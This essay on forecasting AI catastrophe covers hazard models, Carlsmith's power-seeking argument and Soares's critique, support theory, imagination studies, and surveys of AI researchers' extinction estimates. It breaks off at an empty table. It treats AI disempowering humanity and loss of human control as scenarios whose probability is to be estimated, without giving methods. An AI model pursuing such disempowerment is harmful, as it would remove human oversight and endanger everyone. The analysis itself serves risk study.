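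The hazard may also depend on what people are doing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates state hazard, the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up every month, even during a pause in development, when there is no step hazard because no stronger model is being trained.

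*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same division and models catastrophe as an absorbing loss of human control over AI. Its reference scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe during the takeoff, the period in which AI capability climbs steeply. Half of the cumulative hazard is state hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the second half of capability development. This implies a 29% chance of catastrophe in the first half and, if the world survives that, a 65% chance in the second. These figures rest on model assumptions, not measurements, but they show why it would be a mistake to average the risk of a takeoff into a yearly rate and project it over centuries. If the danger came entirely from steps and AI stopped advancing, the "ever by" probability would level off.

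### Can a safe state last?

Toby Ord thinks humanity could reach lasting safety without bringing the risk to zero. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's example from the book *The Precipice*. With a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

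0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90%.

The product stays well above zero however many centuries pass, because the risks add up to only 10%. Ord suggests such a decline might be feasible because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would help in many centuries at once, and because there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to invent. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who has more concrete reasons for expecting the rate to approach zero within a few centuries. For example, cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation could protect people from engineered diseases, and local production could let industry regrow after a disruption.

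Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. History seems to be against them, since even Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve. But they think AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse:

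- Leaders die and their successors want something else, whereas an AI system need not age, and an institution could keep copies of it in many places.
- Records decay and people reinterpret them. Digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values almost perfectly, and the institution could restart an unaltered copy of an AI to judge any new situation.
- Rivals invade and soldiers rebel. A world government with loyal AI systems would have no outside rivals on Earth and would not depend on human soldiers.

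The argument is about whether long-term stability is feasible, and it assumes that somebody solves the problem of giving AI the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. They consider alien civilisations the most likely source of disruption to a civilisation that lasts longer.

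Lock-in would also work for bad values. A dictatorship could use the same methods to make itself permanent, so a model that includes a lasting good state because of lock-in should include lasting bad ones too. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent bad regime to the example above raises the eventual share of bad endings from 20% to a third. A safe state also isn't necessarily a good one, since a civilisation could be secure but miserable.

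The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. Pessimists think risk is high now because new technology has given people new means of destruction. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* argues that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, since future technology will be more powerful still. Pessimists who expect risk to drop sharply therefore need to explain why, and Thorstad finds the available explanations weak.

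One explanation for why the risk might fall is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty, far less than the pessimists need. Another explanation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since the technology for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could deflect one toward it.

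How long the danger lasts matters as much as whether it ends. At a risk of 20% per century, the figure Thorstad uses for pessimism, the chance of surviving a two-century dangerous period is 64%. The chance falls to 11% for ten centuries and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

Thorstad's objections are good reasons not to assume a safe future, but they don't show that one is impossible. Thorstad also explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, which is the route Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. A forecaster who can't decide whether a safe state is attainable should put a probability on it. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is attainable, with a 2% chance of reaching permanent security each year if so, gets a 24% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and 60% in the long run.

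The choice of model can matter more than the data. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years under several assumptions about how the hazard behaves. The median estimates ranged from about 1% to 49%, and nearly all of that spread came from the assumptions. A single long-run estimate of existential risk therefore mostly reflects whether its author believes civilisation can reach a lasting safe state.

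### Which side has to get every step right?

Humanity survives a long period only if it survives every year of it, while a catastrophe needs to happen in only one. Survival is therefore a conjunction and catastrophe a disjunction. But a forecaster can just as easily describe catastrophe as a conjunction, by listing the steps that must all happen to cause it.

Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The first four, discussed earlier, multiply to about 14%. The last two, that AI systems go on to disempower humanity entirely and that this is an existential catastrophe, lower the total to roughly 5% by 2070. A year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

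Nate Soares thinks that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps pushes the answer down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares points out that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step, so they stay near 50%. With *n* steps, the product then drifts toward 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Soares's own numbers for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. When Soares scored all six steps of the same argument off the cuff, the product was only 69%.

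Soares then splits survival into conditions in the same way. Suppose humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent and takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but uses them to show that a forecaster who sounds moderate can reach a small chance of either catastrophe or survival, depending on which one they split.

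Carlsmith had also tried phrasing the premises positively, so that the reader estimates the chance of things going well. Soares replies that this changes nothing, because survival is still a disjunction that needs only one premise to fail. A 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replies that some claims are more conjunctive than others. Being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several unlikely events, so it is right to estimate its chance by multiplying probabilities. Carlsmith also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and every such exception raises the chance of survival above 22.5%.

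Multiplication is valid as long as each probability takes the earlier steps as given, but people don't raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard or very easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, it is strong evidence that control is hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct probability of all three steps is therefore 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

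The same mistake lowers the chance of survival when survival is the side that somebody splits. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers *N* independent threats to a civilisation and assumes that, for each one, every survival rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance of surviving them all is then 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, before any further evidence. Ten threats leave a chance of about 0.1%. Yet somebody who relabels "pandemics" as "natural pandemics" and "engineered pandemics" and applies the rule again has just halved humanity's prospects without learning anything. (Splitting an outcome into alternative routes usually has the opposite effect on people's estimates, and raises the total.)

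Forecasters can check their estimates by adding the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe, which must total 100%. If they split each outcome into three steps and give each step a 50% chance, each outcome gets 12.5%, and the total is only 25%.

### A very good future as a product

This arithmetic is stricter for good futures if a single flaw can spoil them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Their example of a flawed future is one full of happy, free clones, which lacks diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, they average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

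Moorhouse and MacAskill then draw each factor independently at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is 2<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible, scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half that value.

As with Carlsmith's premises, the result depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times as high. The result also depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. Moorhouse and MacAskill list more than a dozen issues that future people could get wrong, including the treatment of digital minds, the division of resources in space and the balance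 between happiness and suffering. It is easy to add to such a list, and each new factor halves the expected value in their model.

They also require far more than a good outcome in the ordinary sense. They define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50%. One test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, with no war and very little suffering. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* explains that they intuitively much prefer a guarantee of this world to a 10% chance of the very best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken. A forecaster judging whether AI will make life much better by a stated measure, such as life expectancy, would still count the common-sense utopia as a success, however far it falls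 short of the best future.

A low probability for a near-best future therefore doesn't imply a high one for catastrophe, because most of the probability may lie between them. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* argues against the common picture in which powerful AI leads either to everyone's death or to something like utopia. It predicts a compromise among many people and interests, as today, and so puts much more weight on outcomes in between. The model with permanent security leaves out these outcomes, since every future in it ends in either catastrophe or safety. Its 80% chance of eventual safety is only the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so a forecaster would need to estimate separately how good life in those safe futures would be.

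## Do outcomes that are easier to imagine get higher probabilities?

A forecast based on distorted probabilities is unreliable even if its arithmetic is correct. A forecaster with no past frequency to start from may judge how likely an outcome is by how easily an example comes to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this shortcut in 1973 and called it the *availability heuristic*. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember or picture than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is easy to picture for some other reason, such as a film they saw last week.

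Psychologists have studied how the ease of imagining an outcome affects the probability people give it, using elections, illnesses and cars that won't start. How much this effect distorts forecasts about AI depends on how far those results apply to them.

### Picturing an event

Before the 1976 US presidential election, an experimenter told 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance than the others did (Carroll, 1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Carter won, so their forecasts were closer to the truth, but only because of the outcome they had been told to imagine.

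In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, which is a reward for playing well. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined event came about. This made no further difference, so imagining the event was apparently enough.

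Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked some people to imagine winning a contest and others to imagine being arrested for a crime (*Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, 1982). Both groups came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. In another experiment, 47% of householders who had imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed to it, compared with 20% of those who had only heard about its benefits. This may show that imagining something makes people want it, rather than think it likelier. These results don't show a stronger effect for bad events. If picturing a catastrophe makes it seem likelier, picturing a good future should do the same, provided that people manage to picture it.

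Imagining an event repeatedly may strengthen the effect. In Szpunar and Schacter (2013), *Get Real*, 30 students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the experimenters combined these at random. For each combination, the students invented a positive, negative or neutral event that could happen within the next five years. The next day they imagined some of the events once and others four times, and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

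| Invented event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition raised the ratings of both kinds of emotional event, while the small rise for neutral events could easily have been chance. The emotional events were rated less plausible than the neutral ones at first, but after repetition all three kinds had nearly the same ratings, as the final column shows. It is hard to tell whether this made the students' judgments worse, because nobody checked which events came true.

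The experiment also gives reason to doubt that ease of imagining explains the effect. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most tended to find the repeated events easier to imagine (a correlation of 0.42), but the correlation with emotional arousal was stronger (0.59). Szpunar and Schacter warn that these correlations don't establish a cause. If arousal is the cause, extinction might seem more plausible because it is horrifying rather than because it is easy to describe. In a later experiment with 22 people, reported in *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), often-repeated events again got higher plausibility ratings, 2.93 compared with 2.60.

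A newer experiment did not find the effect for events people had already thought about. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, asked 187 students to list their personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. For each goal, one group then vividly imagined success three times. The other three groups imagined unrelated positive events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters. Immediately afterwards, the four groups' ratings did not differ reliably.

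Ten minutes later, the students who had imagined their goals rated success as less likely than the letter-searchers did, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Most of that difference probably comes from the statistical model's adjustment for how emotional each task felt. The imaginers rated theirs 4.41 and the letter-searchers 0.94. In the model, each extra point of emotion goes with a likelihood rating about 0.08 higher, or 0.28 for the whole gap. Without the adjustment, the difference would be only about 0.03. Either way, imagining success didn't raise the ratings, perhaps because the students had pictured graduating many times before they came to the laboratory. AI researchers who have argued about extinction for years may be in the same position, in which case one more vivid scenario would hardly change their estimates.

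A higher estimate after imagining an outcome isn't always a mistake. *Risks, real and imagined* (Bulley and Schacter, 2021) discusses a study in which imagining a personal case of COVID-19 transmission, such as a dinner guest who starts coughing, raised older adults' sense of risk and led them to look for more information. Older adults were at high risk from the disease, so imagining the scenario may have corrected an estimate that was too low.

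### Trying to picture an event and failing

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) studied what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students about a made-up illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms (Big Think gives fatigue and aching muscles as examples). Others read about symptoms that few people can picture having, such as an inflamed liver. Within each group, some students only read the description, while others also imagined catching the illness.

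Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to fall ill than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the obscure symptoms had the opposite effect. The students seem to have treated their difficulty as a sign that the illness was unlikely, although it was not evidence of how fast the illness was spreading.

The same thing could happen with a good future. Suppose somebody asks a forecaster to picture the world in 2100 after AI has gone well. The forecaster thinks of cured diseases and short working hours but, as Orwell and Karnofsky described, struggles to add anything else convincing. If the forecaster takes that difficulty as evidence against the good future, they will give it a lower probability than if nobody had asked them to picture it. A well-meant exercise in imagining positive futures could therefore make them seem less likely.

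But the experiment doesn't clearly imply that people will give catastrophe a higher probability. Sherman and colleagues varied how easy an outcome was to picture, which can differ from how easy it is to describe. "An inflamed liver" takes three words to describe, and it was still hard to imagine. Extinction is clearly easier to describe than a good future, but it may also be hard to picture. Everybody understands "AI kills everyone", but many people who try to picture how a computer program would kill eight billion of them get stuck, and some conclude that it couldn't happen. For these people, the difficulty of imagining extinction lowers the probability they give it. I know of no measurement showing whether people find extinction by AI or a good future harder to picture.

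The number of reasons people try to list can also affect how they judge a risk. Psychologists have asked people to list either three things they do that raise their risk of heart disease, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. Among people with no family history of the disease, those who listed eight rated their risk lower than those who listed three, despite having written down more reasons to worry. People with a family history instead took the longer list as evidence of a higher risk, presumably because they had more cause to think about what was on it.

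Someone who tries to list eight good effects of AI might likewise end up more pessimistic than someone who stops at three. This should depend on how seriously they take the question. The heart-disease result gives some hope that professional forecasters pay more attention to what they list than to how hard it was to think of.

*Availability Heuristic Considered Ambiguous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the classic availability results come from the feeling of ease or from what people actually recall. The two are usually confounded, since people who find recall easy also produce more examples. The essay cites an experiment by Michaela Wänke and colleagues (1995) that separates them. Participants wrote down words beginning with "t" and words with "t" as the third letter, then judged which kind was more common. Some wrote on paper printed with faint rows of t's and were told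 that the pattern would make words beginning with "t" easier to recall. They judged such words less common than did participants who were told that the pattern would make recall harder. Because they could attribute the ease to the paper, they stopped treating that ease as evidence of how common the words were.

This suggests an inexpensive experiment. Researchers could tell half the participants beforehand that nearly everybody finds good futures hard to describe, however likely they are. If that half then gives a good future a higher probability than the other half does, the feeling of difficulty had been lowering people's estimates.

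### Splitting one outcome into several

People can also make an outcome more available without picturing it, by *unpacking* it into named alternatives, such as the different diseases that could cause a death. The six premises in Carlsmith's argument are not alternatives in this sense, because all of them must hold.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated this with cars in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the complete tree put 7.8% of failures in that last branch.

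Other participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Judging by the first group's answers, "all other problems" should now have covered 46.8% of failures, but participants gave it 14%. When the missing branches were the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, it should have covered 61.1%, but participants gave it 22.7%. They spread most of the missing probability over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, even though they already knew about parts such as the battery. People also attributed more failures to a single branch when it was split in two.

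Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler turned such findings into a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s*(*A*), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

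P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If *A* can happen in two separate ways, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*(*A*<sub>2</sub>).

The parts of an outcome together have at least as much support as the whole, because naming them reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had already considered more prominent.

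In one study, Stanford undergraduates estimated the share of deaths due to various causes. They attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes as a single category, but students who judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately gave estimates that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The six separate categories cover every death exactly once, so their shares should total 100%, but the estimates added up to 126%.

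Here is what the theory implies for AI, with invented numbers. Let catastrophe have a support of 1 and everything else a support of 9, so that catastrophe gets a probability of 10%. Now somebody splits catastrophe into engineered pandemics, AI takeover and all other routes, and each of the three has a support of 0.6. Their total is 1.8, and the probability of catastrophe becomes

1.8 / (1.8 + 9) ≈ 17%.

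The probability changed even though nobody learned anything new about AI. If the forecaster also splits the alternative into parts, and its support grows by the same proportion, to 16.2, the probability returns to 10%.

In support theory, the probabilities of an event and its complement always add up to 100%. A forecaster who has just raised catastrophe to 17% will therefore lower everything else to 83%, and the earlier check of adding up the two sides won't reveal the problem. (Forecasters can use unpacking deliberately to test how firm an estimate is, by seeing how much it moves.)

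The formula applies to good outcomes as well as catastrophes. "AI goes well" could happen in a huge number of ways, so unpacking it should add a lot of support. But people who study AI risk have good reasons to list the ways AI could go wrong, since they want to prevent them, and less reason to list the ways it could go right or make little difference. A long list of dangers beside a single line reading "no catastrophe" probably makes catastrophe seem too likely, just as leaving the battery out of a fault tree makes people underestimate the causes that aren't listed.

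Unpacking an outcome into parts usually raises its judged probability, but Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* that it can lower it when the parts are poor examples of the whole. People thought death from disease less likely when the description listed a few uncommon causes "or any other disease" than when it mentioned disease alone. The uncommon causes drew attention away from the common ones. Unpacking a good future into longer lives and cheaper energy would therefore probably raise its judged probability, while unpacking it into uploaded minds and alien-sounding pleasures might lower it. Starting a list of catastrophes with the strangest ones might likewise make catastrophe seem less likely.

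### Scenarios and real forecasts

Students guessing about deaths and cars have little practice at forecasting, and experts might do better. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades, gave specialists scenario exercises and describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). One exercise was about Quebec's possible secession from Canada, and another was about Japan. Participants judged the probabilities of broad outcomes and of more specific scenarios that could lead to them.

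Working through the scenarios raised participants' probability estimates. They found one story after another plausible and gave too much probability to too many of them. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes in Quebec then added up to more than 100%, so the estimates could not all be right.

Tetlock divides forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters overall, but the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more. Hedgehogs can dismiss scenarios that don't fit their big idea, while foxes are good at seeing how almost anything might happen, which becomes a weakness when they are given a whole set of scenarios. Open-mindedness therefore offers little protection against this error and may even make it worse.

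Tetlock found a similar effect with past events. Experts on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis judged a violent ending more probable after they had considered the separate ways the crisis could have turned violent. They already knew how it had ended, and most had presumably thought about the alternatives before. This is evidence that years of study don't make people immune, although the experiment on students' goals seemed to suggest they might. The results may differ because the students pictured outcomes they already had in mind, while the historians had to consider each route to violence separately.

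Scenarios of change, including hopeful ones, generally gained probability in these exercises, while the continuation of things as they were lost it, so the exercises were not a test of pessimism. Quebec is still in Canada, so the scenarios of separation took probability away from the right answer. If forecasts about AI behave the same way, vivid stories of extinction and abundance should both gain probability at the expense of the less dramatic futures in between. The Canadian exercise doesn't show that dramatic futures for AI are overrated, though, because it shows only that a scenario can raise a probability without new evidence, and the probability may have been too low to begin with.

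### Which futures come to mind

People can only imagine or unpack the outcomes they think of, so it matters which outcomes come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate the frequency of some causes of death and underestimate others that kill about as many. They overestimated dramatic causes like tornadoes and underestimated quiet ones like asthma. They also tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, so vividness may not be why someone overestimates a rare catastrophe. All these events were bad, so the study doesn't show whether bad futures come to mind more easily than good ones.

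For the future of one's own country, in much of the West, they do. Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, gave 435 Americans and 477 Britons one minute each to list positive and negative events in their own future, and the same for their country's. The average numbers were:

| Future | Positive events | Negative events |
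|---|---|---|
| Their own (both countries) | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| The United States | 2.04 | 2.99 |
| The United Kingdom | 1.64 | 2.86 |

Participants could think of nearly as many good events as bad ones in their own futures, but far more bad ones than good in their country's. The survey ran in March and April 2020, as the first COVID-19 lockdowns began, and the answers mention the pandemic at least 950 times. The pandemic may explain why participants didn't think of more good events than bad for themselves, as earlier studies had mostly found. But when Yamashiro and colleagues repeated the exercise with 101 people in April 2022, after most restrictions had ended, participants still thought of more bad events than good for their country.

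The events people list don't show how likely they think each one is, since someone can think of four possible disasters and one likely success. In the 2020 survey, people who listed a larger share of good events for their country were more hopeful about its future. The correlation was modest, at 0.33, which leaves about nine tenths of the variation in hope unexplained. The causation could also run the other way, since hopeful people may find good events easier to think of.

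Chinese participants don't show the same tilt. For *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought*, Yao, Multhaup and Salter (2025) asked 862 Americans and 686 people in mainland China in 2022 to list events in their country's future and rate how positive and how negative each one was. Chinese participants rated around 90% of their events as mainly positive, compared with about half for Americans. The rest included neutral events, so the Americans listed, if anything, slightly more good events than bad ones.

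This study also differs from most earlier work on Americans. Yao and colleagues list five earlier Western studies of national futures. Four found a negative tilt and one found none. How the studies asked their questions could be part of the reason. Some of the earlier ones asked people what they were excited or worried about, or set separate tasks for good and bad events, whereas Yao and colleagues let participants list any events and rate them afterwards. But they used the same method in both countries, so the method can't explain why the Chinese answers were so much more positive than the American ones.

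In earlier Chinese studies, participants judged their own future and their country's side by side, and may have felt that they ought to be equally loyal to both. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Chinese anticipate their country’s future to be as bright as their personal future* by assigning each participant to imagine only one of the two futures. They tested 226 students at Peking University and 220 other adults, who imagined one event in the next week, one in the next year and one in 10 to 15 years. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), students rated the most distant events 5.36 on average for themselves and 5.67 for China. The other adults' averages were 5.74 and 5.79. Neither group showed a reliable gap between personal and national futures at any distance.

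Wang and colleagues collected these answers in 2020, during the pandemic, so a frightening year alone does not produce the Western pattern. They suggest possible reasons for the Chinese optimism, including strong national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country and news coverage that stresses the positive. They also acknowledge that their design may not have eliminated self-censorship, so the Chinese answers may not fully reflect what people privately expected. Even so, the Western pattern is evidently not a fixed feature of the human mind.

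That matters for the earlier explanations of pessimism. If good collective futures were hard to imagine simply because they are good and collective, people in Beijing should find them hard to imagine too. Perhaps only a whole utopia is hard to imagine, and a new railway or a successful space mission is easy enough. Participants in these studies were asked for single events, which are closer to measurable forecasts than to visions of the good life, and none had to describe a world transformed by AI.

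### The missing experiment

There doesn't appear to be a published experiment that varies how easily people can imagine good and bad AI futures and then compares the probabilities they give. The idea that vivid catastrophes inflate people's fear of AI should be tested against forecasts about AI, because it is easy to believe and a conclusion can seem convincing just because it fits a good story. A chapter in the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* makes a similar point about Kahneman and Tversky, whose puzzles persuaded readers partly because they were easy to imagine.

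Such an experiment could use the same design as the study of the invented illness. Everybody would read the same evidence about AI and answer the same two questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and whether US life expectancy will reach 95 in that year. One group would only read the evidence before answering. The others would also picture one of the two outcomes, some with familiar, concrete details and some in abstract terms that are hard to visualise. The details would have to illustrate the outcome without giving any new reason to expect it. This is difficult because a convincing account of how an AI might escape human control is also an argument that it could.

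If ease of imagining matters, people who pictured the concrete version should give a higher probability than people who only read, and people who struggled to picture the abstract version should give a lower one. If the effect is the same size for both outcomes, the bias in actual forecasts would depend on which futures people hear about and try to picture, and a society with better stories about good futures would have the opposite bias. If only the catastrophe's probability changed, that would be much stronger evidence that catastrophes have a special advantage.

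Participants should also rate how easy the outcome was to imagine and how detailed and upsetting their picture of it was, because the study of repeated imagining could not separate these. Some participants should be experienced forecasters, since Tetlock's exercises affected the open-minded ones most. A few questions should be about good and bad AI developments due within a year, so that researchers can check whether imagining made the forecasts less accurate or only raised them.

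## What probabilities do experts give to good and bad AI outcomes?

Until somebody runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is the probabilities experts already give. Nobody knows the right figures, so a high estimate for catastrophe doesn't prove a bias. We can learn more by comparing what the same people say about good and bad outcomes, or by seeing how their answers change when a survey rewords the question.

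### Good and bad outcomes in one question

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave 10% to the best outcome and 5% to the worst, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

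In 2016 the medians had been 20% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. So the typical researcher became less hopeful by taking probability away from the best outcome, without adding any to the worst. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for extremely bad outcomes even fell, from 14% to 9%. That was the year in which ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters made the dangers of AI a familiar subject. If hearing a frightening story more often were enough to raise its probability, the mean should have gone up. (The 2022 sample was smaller and came from only two conferences, but in 2023 the researchers from those two conferences answered much like everybody else.)

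### Extinction in a question of its own

The same survey gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction alone. In the version with the most answers, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for a new audience.

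The median for extinction or disempowerment matches the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, but the mean is nearly twice the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes. If anything, it should be lower, because "extremely bad" can cover other disasters too, and respondents to the five-way question had to assume that very capable AI would arrive.

Support theory predicts a difference in this direction, because only the five-way question spells out the alternatives to catastrophe. A simpler explanation is that people with no idea may give 20% to each of five options but 50% to a yes-or-no question. A few such answers would raise the mean without changing the median. Some respondents may also consider disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. The survey had no matching question that asked only about rapid growth in human flourishing, so it is unknown whether the probability given to a good extreme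 would have risen as much if it had been asked about separately.

A second version of the extinction question named a cause, the inability of humans to control advanced AI. Of the 661 people who answered it, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the 1,321 who answered the general version. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. With samples of these sizes, though, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

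This survey doesn't settle whether Cowen is right that long reflection makes people gloomier. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little, but the first group may have thought more because they were already worried. For good outcomes, two breakdowns in the paper's appendix contradict each other. In one, the people who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability, 15% against 10%. In the other, they were much less likely than the rest to give such outcomes more than 10%.

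In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer results, and Grace replied that those from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison, though three years is a long time in this field. The study put the extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Such models learn from human writing, so the 10% probably reflects what people have written about AI more than independent insight.

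### Who answers

Answers vary far more between audiences than between wordings of the question. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes this partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to differences in wording and timing.

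Individual researchers who make the news also tend to give estimates well above the survey medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gives extinction more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because their dates and conditions differ.

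Everyone in the 2022 tournament answered the same question. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median AI expert 3%, and the median specialist in existential risk 4.75%. Extinction was equally easy for every group to describe, so something other than ease of description must explain the twelvefold difference between superforecasters and existential risk specialists.

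### Catastrophes as events, benefits as quantities

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

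| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
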